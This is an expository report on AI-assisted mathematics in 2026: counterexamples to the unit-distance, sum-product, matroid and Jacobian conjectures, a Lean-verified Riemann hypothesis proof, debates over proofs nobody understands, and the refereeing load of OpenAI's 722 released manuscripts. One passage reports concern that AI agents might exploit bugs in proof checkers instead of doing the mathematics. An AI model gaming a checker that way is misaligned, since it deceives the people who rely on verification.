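The finished proof is a few pages long and assumes one or two semesters of graduate number theory. Wang thought its short length had made checking easier, because people might not have been willing to go through the details of a longer proof.

### Applying the idea elsewhere

A short proof is not always the best one to build on. The simplified version gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, because k has to be enormous. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) sharpens every step to reach 1.014, and is about as long as OpenAI's paper. By about 25 May, people posting online had raised this to 1.0358, partly by having ChatGPT 5.5 Pro search for better sets of primes. The community page *Erdős unit distance exponent* marks these later improvements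 as unverified, though Tao accepts the latest figure in his July post. Sawin also showed that this method cannot give an exponent above about 1.243, so nobody need use it to try to reach the best upper bound, 4/3.

The first major generalisation took about a week. For a finite set A of numbers, let A + A be the set of sums of two members and AA the set of products. The numbers from 1 to n have few sums but many products, and the reverse is true of the powers of 2. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that at least one of the two sets always has nearly |A|² members, where |A| is the size of A. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) constructs arbitrarily large sets of real numbers for which A + A and AA both have at most |A|^(2 − c) members, with c a small positive constant. These sets also come from number systems of growing degree. The conjecture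 remains open for whole numbers.

OpenAI's counterexample had prompted them to return to the problem, but they came up with all the main ideas themselves and needed much less number theory. By July the technique was called "vertical amplification", a name Tao credits to a paper by Pohoata. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026), another July paper on distances between points, cites both the nine-author note and Tao's post.

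### Examples and talks

Thomas Bloom wrote a blog post for what he calls the "me-of-a-month-ago", someone who knew combinatorics but not much algebraic number theory. Bloom (2026), in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, published on 31 May, begins with an example that needs no number theory at all. The set

A = {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}

has 26 different sums of two members but only 25 different differences. This looks like an accident of small numbers. But take all lists of d members of A, and add or subtract them one position at a time. There are now 26^d sums and 25^d differences. Since 26 is about 25^1.012, the number of sums is always the number of differences to the power 1.012, however large d is. Repeating a tiny advantage in many dimensions has turned it into a better exponent. The unit-distance and sum-product constructions do the same thing, but they also have to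 fit the many-dimensional set into a plane or a line, and that is where the number theory comes in.

A talk can introduce people to a problem long before they have anything to contribute. Wang had first heard of the unit-distance problem more than ten years earlier, in a lecture by Po-Shen Loh, and had not thought about it much since. That lecture concentrated on geometry and combinatorics. Wang writes that he has only now begun to appreciate the role of number theory, so a lecturer today would presumably give a rather different talk.

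### A general method from one counterexample

Every matroid has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, whose coefficients are never negative. Researchers conjectured in 2016 that these coefficients are always log-concave, meaning that the square of each one is at least the product of its two neighbours. In 2017 others conjectured that all the zeros of the polynomial are real. The second conjecture implies the first, but a counterexample to the second may not disprove the first.

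On 13 July 2026 the agent Rethlas found a counterexample to the second conjecture after a run of just under five hours. People who read it then turned it into a way of designing polynomials. Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of matroids need not be unimodal*, start with all the points of a finite geometry and delete some of them. If the deleted set is small in a precise sense, the coefficient of t^j is the number of j-dimensional subspaces whose points have all been deleted. One gets a particular coefficient by choosing which points to delete.

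They first delete a whole six-dimensional subspace over the two-element number system, which gives the coefficients

1, 63, 651, 1395, 651, 63, 1.

Then they delete 589 more points, placed so that they complete no further subspaces. Each adds 1 to the coefficient of t and changes nothing else. The polynomial becomes

1 + 652t + 651t² + 1395t³ + 651t⁴ + 63t⁵ + t⁶.

Its coefficients fall from 652 to 651 and then rise to 1395. The square of 651 is 423,801, while 652 × 1395 is 909,540, so this example refutes both conjectures. The matroid has 130,419 elements, too many to list, but a reader can understand in a few minutes why the example works.

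Cheng and Liu finished the paper before the end of July. It includes a second, geometric proof of the counting rule. They thank Matt Larson for comments that substantially improved the results and the exposition. Follow-up work includes an October paper, *Real-rootedness of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials of sparse paving matroids* (2026), about one family of matroids.

### Making the Jacobian counterexample look natural

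The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps from a space to itself. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how it stretches small volumes. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the conjecture says, the map has an inverse that is also polynomial. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample on social media without explaining it. With u = 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

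u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy),

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot have an inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it the same day in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

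The check doesn't explain where the formulas came from. The determinant of such a map could have degree 18, and a polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients. All but one must vanish, yet the three formulas have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total. (Tao's account says 1,299 must vanish, but its formula gives 1,329.) Other people soon explained the example geometrically. Tao wanted an explanation with little algebraic geometry and as few "miracles" as possible, and posted one the next day on What's new, as *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

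He starts from multiplication of polynomials. Multiply a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q, and the result is a cubic. In general one cannot recover L and Q from it. For instance, x(x − 1)(x + 1) is

- x times x² − 1,
- x − 1 times x² + x,
- x + 1 times x² − x.

Three different inputs give the same output, as the three points above do. If L and Q change only slightly, the roots of the cubic move only slightly, so one can still tell which root came from L, provided that L and Q had no root in common. Multiplication therefore behaves as a counterexample should, because different inputs can give the same output only when they are not close together.

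The next task is to get the dimensions right. In two variables, write L = az + bw and Q = cz² + dzw + ew². There are five coefficients going in and four coming out. One can double L and halve Q without changing the product, and Tao removes this freedom by requiring that

a²e − abd + b²c = 1.

The left side is zero exactly when L and Q share a root, so this also guarantees that nearby inputs give different outputs. He then fixes one coefficient of the cubic:

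ad + bc = 1.

That leaves three dimensions on each side.

The set defined by these two equations is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, which is unusual for a set defined this way. When a is not zero, one can choose a, b and c freely and solve for d and e. When a is zero, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b = c = 1 and leave d and e free. Tao finds three coordinates that cover both cases, using formulas with no division by a. In these coordinates, multiplying L and Q gives Alpöge's map, up to a simple change of variables.

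Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why the last step works. But a reader now has to accept only a few surprises, and knows where they occur, instead of more than a thousand cancellations. Other attempts explain less. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which terms appear in the formulas but not why they have those coefficients.

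### A longer proof

Alpöge's construction of a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere is much harder to understand than a counterexample that fits on three lines. A complex structure would let mathematicians do calculus with complex numbers on the sphere. The ordinary two-dimensional sphere has one, and mathematicians had ruled it out for all others except the six-dimensional one. The manuscript, which Claude produced under Alpöge's direction, is 108 pages long. According to Liu, P. Engel has since written a self-contained exposition and B. Alexeev has formalised the proof in Lean.

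The Lean proof establishes that the structure exists, provided the formal statement is faithful. Even so, Liu reported in November that experts considered the construction plausible and were still examining it. They can start with Engel's exposition instead of the 108 pages. Liu, who helps build proving agents, thinks people who explain a solution contribute more to human understanding than those who find it with AI, and far more than those who build the tools.

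### The signs of difficulty that polishing removes

Polished AI prose can hide where an argument is hard. Tao calls the signs of difficulty in human papers "natural friction", as opposed to artificial friction such as typos and poor organisation. His example is a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which Tao covered with frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through papers like this one, and later he sought them out.

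This is one exceptional reader's experience, not a test of how well people learn from different kinds of proof. Difficult papers can also drive readers away from a subject, as Thurston's did with foliations. Tao's distinction is still useful, because friction helps only where the mathematics is hard. Models often dwell on the routine parts instead, as the First Proof referees found. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, suggests that this is because routine steps appear many times in the training data and new ones do not. He thinks people who publish such a proof have a duty to correct this, for instance by replacing a long calculation with a concept or a picture.

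The nine mathematicians described some of the difficulty that the proof doesn't show. Sawin explained why the unit-distance idea is harder to find than it looks. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix a different number system and take more and more points from it. This gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever system one picks, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of bounded degree, without success. He had thought of letting the degree grow but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Someone who read only the finished proof might think that letting the degree grow was a routine choice.

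A model's chain of thought can also partly show how it found a proof. Arul Shankar read the one for the unit-distance proof and saw the model run quickly through a wide range of ideas until it reached a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that". From there it worked quite methodically towards the proof. OpenAI has published an abridged version of this chain of thought.

### Where models help with explanation

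Models have helped people digest many of these proofs, mostly by doing small, well-defined tasks. Tao used AI tools to get first summaries of the unit-distance arguments and to learn the basics of algebraic number theory. ChatGPT helped the nine mathematicians find a convenient reference for a standard bound.

GPT-5.5 Pro also improved the sum-product proof. Bloom and colleagues needed to show that certain numbers, called units, cannot be too close together, and had planned to cite a fairly complicated theorem by Schinzel. The model suggested a short argument instead. Each unit u in their number systems has several "conjugates", real numbers that satisfy the same equation as u. Suppose that the absolute values of all of them lie strictly between 0.618… and 1.618…, the golden ratio and its reciprocal. Consider

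u² + 1/u² − 2.

If u is not 1 or −1, then every conjugate of this number lies strictly between 0 and 1, and so does their product. But the product must be a whole number, and no whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1. The only such units are therefore 1 and −1. The new argument is easier to check and remember.

Claude Mythos contributed a whole alternative proof. It gives a weaker unit-distance result than OpenAI's, with n^(1 + c/log log log n) pairs, but needs less number theory. Its number systems come from adjoining the square roots of many ordinary primes. Because both the degree and the number of primes grow, the construction falls between Erdős's and OpenAI's. Tao used it to place all three on one scale and saw how it made the other two easier to understand. He remarked that someone could easily have found it first and then improved it to OpenAI's result.

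In the published accounts, people still decided what needed explaining and to whom. Bloom knew what he had not understood a month earlier, and Tao chose to avoid algebraic geometry because of his own background. The accounts do not show how well a model would write the whole explanation, but Pixton found models poor at explaining papers.

In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) doubts that digestion can replace writing proofs. He argues that people understand best what they have written up themselves, and he dismisses Tao's Jacobian post as a report of AI-generated thoughts. That goes beyond what Tao disclosed, which was only that he discussed aspects of the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. Weinreich's point about writing is stronger, but it applies mainly to people who only read a proof. Tao wrote both of his digestions as exercises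 for himself, and Sawin found his simplification by reworking the argument. Someone who only asks a model for a summary gets much less practice.

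## Whether a verified proof that nobody understands is finished

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. By the next day other people had established that the theorem was true. Nobody could explain the whole proof, including Alpöge, who had not yet mastered much of the mathematics it uses. Two weeks later, mathematicians can explain part of it, but the only complete proof of the hardest step is still in code.

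### What the hypothesis says

The zeta function begins as an infinite sum,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Euler showed that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime, so facts about ζ are also facts about primes. Mathematicians extend ζ to complex numbers s and ask where it equals zero. Some zeros are at the negative even numbers, and these cause no difficulty. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the others lie on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. If he was right, this would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*.

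Alpöge's code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of ζ whose terms carry a repeating pattern of weights, such as

1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …

This one helps compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3.

### What people checked

Checking the statement took little work, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that two independent programs confirmed it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compared the Mathlib files he used with the official ones, byte for byte, which rules out a doctored definition. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*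 (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

After the kernel bug that let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July, nobody wanted to rely on a single checker. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. One of them, the newly created con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, though that formal proof assumes set theory. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that people worried an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He has not yet seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

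The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. They left the explanation of its ideas to others.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and the edition meant for readers has 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the compact edition through six kernels, and all accepted it. Volunteers had already tried to shrink the original by deleting unused code, but they could remove at most about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. The compact edition is shorter than the Lean version of the combinatorics textbook that Meta's agents formalised. An ordinary 12-core computer can build the compact edition in an hour or two, while the original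 took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine.

### What people can explain so far

The end of the argument is fairly easy to follow. Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes a sum over the whole numbers n up to y, with the expected trend removed:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y.

Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and zero otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. Each zero of ζ with real part β adds a wave to G(y) whose height grows like y^β. When every β is 1/2, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of a constant. A zero with β = 0.6 would eventually push G(y) far outside that band.

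The waves swing up as well as down, so an upper bound on G(y) is enough to exclude such a zero. If the bound is close enough to √y, no zero can have a real part above 1/2. The zeros come in pairs with real parts β and 1 − β, so none can have a real part below 1/2 either.

The difficulty is in proving the upper bound. Alpöge's proof establishes it for a combination of similar sums, at every point of a stretch from Y to Y^(3/2), for values of Y as large as one likes. Alpöge traces the method to one that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to count the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov's idea was to build a polynomial that vanishes to order m at each of N solutions. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so

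mN ≤ D.

A large m therefore gives a strong bound on N. For ordinary whole numbers, it is hard to find anything that behaves like a repeated zero. The new proof uses a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. For sums up to x, the chain has about √x lifts, or about 1,000 when x = 1,000,000. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that length.

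People have since produced several other accounts:

| Date | Account | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge's Lean code | about 17 million lines | nothing |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 265 pages | thirteen hypotheses |
| 25 November | Sernau's Lean code | about 76,000 or 300,000 lines | nothing |
| 2 December | Holtz's derivation | a short paper | an arithmetic bound |

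Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote the guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and had a 164-page first draft the day after Alpöge's release. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which follow from published theorems, and one main inequality, which gives an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but proves none of them outright.

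*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) builds on Rubinstein's exposition and Sernau's simplification. Its derivation needs an upper bound only on average, at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. It uses inert primes, which stay prime in a larger number system, as 3 and 7 do among the numbers a + bi with a and b integers. Holtz does not derive the arithmetic bound that the argument needs, so both readable accounts lack the part that seems to contain most of the new ideas.

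The finished explanation may be much shorter than the early reports suggested. Alpöge first said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this a joke, gave the real length as 60,000 pages and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Jay scaled the larger figure down in proportion to the compact code and got just under 1,300 pages. With 60,000 pages, the same method gives about 310. This estimate is crude, but experts do read proofs of a few hundred pages.

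### The case that the work is unfinished

Tao has proposed that authors should not publish a result if they cannot give experts a clear talk about it. A Lean certificate does not help them meet this standard, because the audience will ask why the argument works. Alpöge could not have given such a talk about the whole proof in November. But he held back the enormous machine-written paper, and he intends to learn the argument, speak about it and write it up properly. Tao expects digesting the proof to take some time, but points out that in this case people can at least ask a human author questions.

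The test makes more sense for papers than for code. If Alpöge had kept the code to himself until he understood it, Rubinstein and Holtz would have had nothing to work from. Other people can also give the talk. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

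Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish logical proofs from intelligible ones, which contain ideas that people can reuse. They think a proof that nobody understands lacks something more basic. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that proofs are special because they give people reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since a reader can, in principle, go through the argument alone.

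De Toffoli and Duede's point about relying on someone's word is weaker than their point about ideas. They accept that mathematicians routinely trust results from fields they do not know, and anyone with a decent computer can now rerun the check. But rerunning it does not give anyone ideas for the next problem.

An older version of the argument comes from computer science. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to each other, simplifying it, generalising it and using it in other work, not just because a proof exists. This process also tends to expose mistakes. The three rejected the hope that formal proofs would make computer programs trustworthy, because they thought such proofs would be too long and dull for anyone to discuss.

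"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argued in 1979 that people would not read and discuss formal verifications as they do ordinary proofs. This was partly wrong about the Riemann proof. Many people were discussing it within a day, partly because the theorem is famous, but they mostly discussed the software and the formal statement, and very few had read any of the argument. No comparable crowd checked the less famous results that OpenAI released in October. Proof-checking software has largely answered the paper's worry about undetected mistakes, but it cannot simplify a proof or find new uses for it.

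Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Tao, made a related complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof and ten weeks before the Riemann proof. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies treating famous problems as benchmarks. They argued that this harms mathematics because solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding. Their criticism concerns the companies' aims, so it would apply even if every proof the companies released were correct.

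### The case for accepting the theorem now

A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev conjectured that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 outweigh those that leave remainder 1, when each prime p has weight e^(−xp) and x is small. Hardy, Littlewood and Landau later showed that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for the alternating sum shown earlier. Alpöge's theorem covers that function, so Chebyshev's conjecture is true. *On the Fujii conjectures* (Neroli, 2026) uses the same case of the hypothesis to disprove one conjecture from 1988 and prove another. Neither conclusion requires knowledge of theta lifts.

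Users need to know exactly which theorem the code proves. The repeating part of 1/7 = 0.142857… has six digits, the most possible for a denominator of 7. Emil Artin's conjecture implies that for infinitely many primes p, the repeating part of 1/p has the maximum length, p − 1. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967, assuming a version of the Riemann hypothesis for more general number systems, which Alpöge's code does not cover. Alpöge expects the method to extend to that version. Someone who understood the proof might be able to tell whether it does, but someone with only the certificate would have to set a model to work on the question and wait.

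Mathematicians have long relied on proofs that few people have read. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is spread over thousands of journal pages by many authors. Mathematicians used it for about twenty years before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled a serious gap in 2004. If a computer verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people who used the result would have much better evidence that it was true than those mathematicians had for the classification. But the classification is a less helpful precedent for a proof that nobody understands, because specialists did understand its various parts, even if hardly anyone had read them all.

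A readable argument can still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the generalised hypothesis. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Masullo may be able to fix them, but at that point only the unreadable proof had established the hypothesis.

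Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, accepts the result but does not consider the work complete. According to Torres, Aaronson called a Lean certificate the strongest check available and expected the proof to stand, but thought distilling its ideas would take years. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The Lean and Mathlib communities did so the next day. All of them consider explanation important but think it can come after acceptance.

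A new proof of a result sometimes follows quickly. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ralph Furman proved that more than two-thirds of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function ζ are on the critical line and simple, meaning that ζ vanishes only to first order at them. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof of this by Lamzouri from September, a slight improvement by Knausgård from October, and Alpöge's announcement of a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis puts all the nontrivial zeros on the line but does not imply that they are simple.

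Models may also do much of the explaining. Three of them helped Rubinstein produce 265 pages in two days, and Claude helped reduce the code to about 1/200 of its original length. Casey Dunn of Yale had Claude Fable 5.2 write an interactive guide for the public, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026). Most of its chapters cover the zeta function and the primes, which textbooks have explained for more than a century, so it is weak evidence that a model can explain a new argument. Rubinstein's guide is a better test. So far it identifies what needs explaining but does not explain the hardest part.

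### The four-colour precedent

In 1976 mathematicians faced a similar choice over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand patterns of neighbouring countries and showed, largely by hand, that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of them. They then used a computer to show that if a map containing one of these patterns needed five colours, some smaller map would too. So there is no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no map that needs five.

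The later history partly supports both sides. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found an error in the part that people had checked by hand, which Appel and Haken were able to repair. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the proof, gave up, and published their own in 1997 with 633 patterns. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005. The theorem was true, and people were right to use it. But after almost thirty years of simplification and checking, the proof still depended on a computer working through hundreds of cases, and accepting it had not led to the explanation that many people wanted.

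The four-colour proof and the Riemann proof differ in what was hard to understand. People designed the four-colour strategy and could explain it on a blackboard, and left only the cases to the computer. For the Riemann proof, Alpöge supplied an analogy and a direction, but Claude worked out much of the hardest argument, which people are now trying to reconstruct from the code.

This also makes the Riemann proof more promising to study. Naskręcki describes an argument that combines theta lifts with several deep parts of number theory, whereas a list of similar cases may contain no further idea. Much of the original code consists of established theory that Lean's libraries lacked, and Jay reports that the final argument accounts for only 6.6% of the code.

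The evidence for correctness is also much better than it was in 1976, when sceptics had to trust a program written for one problem and hundreds of pages of hand-checked diagrams. The Riemann proof had passed several general-purpose checkers within a day. There is little basis here for the old complaint that nobody can be sure of a computer's work, though critics can still object that nobody has learned enough from the proof.

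### The word "proof", credit and effort

Part of this dispute is about the word "proof", which De Toffoli and Duede put in quotation marks and the Lean and Mathlib communities do not. In De Toffoli and Duede's terms, Alpöge released a logical proof but not yet an intelligible one, and the communities could agree with that. Renaming the proof would not change whether Neroli can rely on the theorem or whether Holtz still has a bound to derive.

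The practical dispute is over what to reward and where experts should spend their time. If all the credit goes to whoever first gets the kernel to accept a proof, a number theorist has little reason to spend a year turning thirteen hypotheses into readable theorems. But withholding all credit until the argument is intelligible ignores a real achievement, since the proof establishes a fact about the primes that had gone unproved for 167 years. It seems fairer to treat proving the result and making the proof intelligible as two contributions, which different people may make.

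Not every verified proof is worth the work of understanding it. For a technical bound with a single application, a certificate may be enough, and experts could reasonably leave the proof unread. Understanding matters much more for the Riemann proof, because number theorists would like to use its method on other functions and number systems. Their next task is to write a readable proof of the arithmetic bound.

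## How refereeing, publication and credit cope with many AI-written proofs

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 did not attract as many checkers as the Riemann proof did. Many dealt with questions that only specialists follow. Mathematicians had not agreed who should check such papers, where they should be published or who should be listed as authors.

### What OpenAI released

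OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 21 September, it announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had settled more than 100 long-standing problems. Two weeks later, the company posted the manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Most of the figures below come from *On mass-produced math* by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), who went through the collection that week. The number of Lean certificates comes from Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

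| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the model tried | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a reported result | 372 | 9% of those tried |
| Problems reported as fully solved | about 234 | 63% of the 372 |
| Problems solved only in special cases | about 100 | 27% of the 372 |
| Manuscripts released | 722 | |
| Manuscripts withdrawn the next day | 3 | |
| Manuscripts with a complete Lean certificate for the main result | 300 | 42% of the remaining 719 |
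| Manuscripts repaired by 10 October | 14 | 2% of the remaining 719 |
| Results released with their prompts | 10 | 3% of the 372 |

The 42% is a share of manuscripts, and one problem can have several, so we cannot infer from it how many of the 372 problems have a complete certificate.

The model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, presumably for a different set of problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the price per result would be closer to $1,100 to $11,000.

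The most celebrated paper proves, in 199 pages, that neither the Riemann zeta function nor any Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The new bound implies that the number of primes up to x differs from its expected value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^24 that is 10^21, while the full Riemann hypothesis gives about 10^12. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human who had done this would have won a Fields Medal at once, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The result held the record for six weeks, until Alpöge released his proof of the full hypothesis.

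### What people have checked since

The three withdrawals came within 24 hours. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Leech and colleagues consider the fourteen repairs normal for research at this level. They are probably right, but the count covers only errors found in the first four days, when people could have read very little of the collection.

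One mistake could sink three papers because the model built some of its results on others. Another manuscript, 62 pages long, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the theorem's proof would stand with probability

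0.95³ ≈ 0.86.

A referee who received only the 62 pages could approve every line and still not know whether the theorem was true.

The zeta paper is the best checked. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and someone outside OpenAI has rerun the Lean proof. Alpöge's theorem has since confirmed the result again, but not the 199-page argument for it.

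Few other checks are on record. The checker OSVerify found errors in eleven preprints, all of which OpenAI could repair, and Turing Agent completed Lean proofs for three more problems. With the withdrawals and the fourteen repairs, these cases involve about 30 manuscripts, or 4% of the collection. Specialists have surely read others without announcing it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning from the collection's introduction that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

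Volunteers have set up projects to sort, improve and discuss the papers. *OpenAI Math Collection*, a catalogue on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, sorts part of the release by field so that people can find papers they are competent to read. It has 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invite anyone from students to professors to improve the write-ups, which they find hard to understand and short of citations. They are also recruiting reviewers by subject. In November a committee of mathematicians opened MathHelm (2026), a site for discussing AI-generated papers. These projects can collect corrections much faster than a journal. But volunteers choose what they read, so a paper without comments may be correct or may have had no readers.

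### How much refereeing the release would need

Suppose a journal editor wanted two referees for each of the 372 results, and each referee needed h hours. The total would be

2 × 372 × h = 744h hours.

Refereeing at the June First Proof meeting took about one and a half person-days per answer, or six hours for each of two referees, which suggests a low value for h. But the answers were short, and the referees had human proofs to compare them with. The experts who checked the results from Danus typically needed one to two weeks.

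| Hours per referee | Total hours | Full-time years, at 1,600 hours each | Volunteers needed, at 40 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4,464 | 2.8 | 112 |
| 40 | 29,760 | 18.6 | 744 |
| 80 | 59,520 | 37.2 | 1,488 |

The middle row seems the most realistic for papers of this length, though it may still be too low for the longest. It means 80 hours of expert time for a result that took the model, then less than six weeks old, the equivalent of three hours. There are enough mathematicians in the world to do this once, but 744 people with the right specialities would each have to give up a week.

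Some results don't need two referees. Leech and colleagues note that the release includes claimed solutions to 90 of the top 500 problems on a list of open problems that AI models ranked by importance. Refereeing only those 90, with two referees spending 40 hours each on every result, would take 7,200 hours, or four and a half full-time years, and someone would first have to judge whether the ranking is sound.

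Lean could reduce the load much further, though the papers themselves would still need referees. If every paper had a complete certificate, experts could read the formal statements for all 719 manuscripts in less than half a working year, at an hour per paper. Certificates for every paper are becoming plausible. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic cut the time to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem from 11 days in September to 30 hours in November.

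Human refereeing is an imperfect standard for comparison. Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 that he had proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Readers found problems, Helfgott believed he had fixed them, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. Lean settled the matter only on 10 November 2026. That same month, the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups and found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, but the papers had been in the literature for years.

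### What mathematicians asked the company to do

OpenAI took advice before releasing its results. After the Fields medallists' letter in September, it approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, who instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they take no money and have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality terms.

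AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a paper post it, submit it to a journal and give talks on it in the usual way. If nobody understands the paper yet, the company that produced it should take on extra duties. OpenAI drew on these recommendations a week later and described what it had done in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

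| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | The company continued |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Its own GitHub repository, while it explores community hosts |
| Publish the prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for each result | Prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and estimates of computing |
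| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Complete certificates for 300 manuscripts |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems tried |
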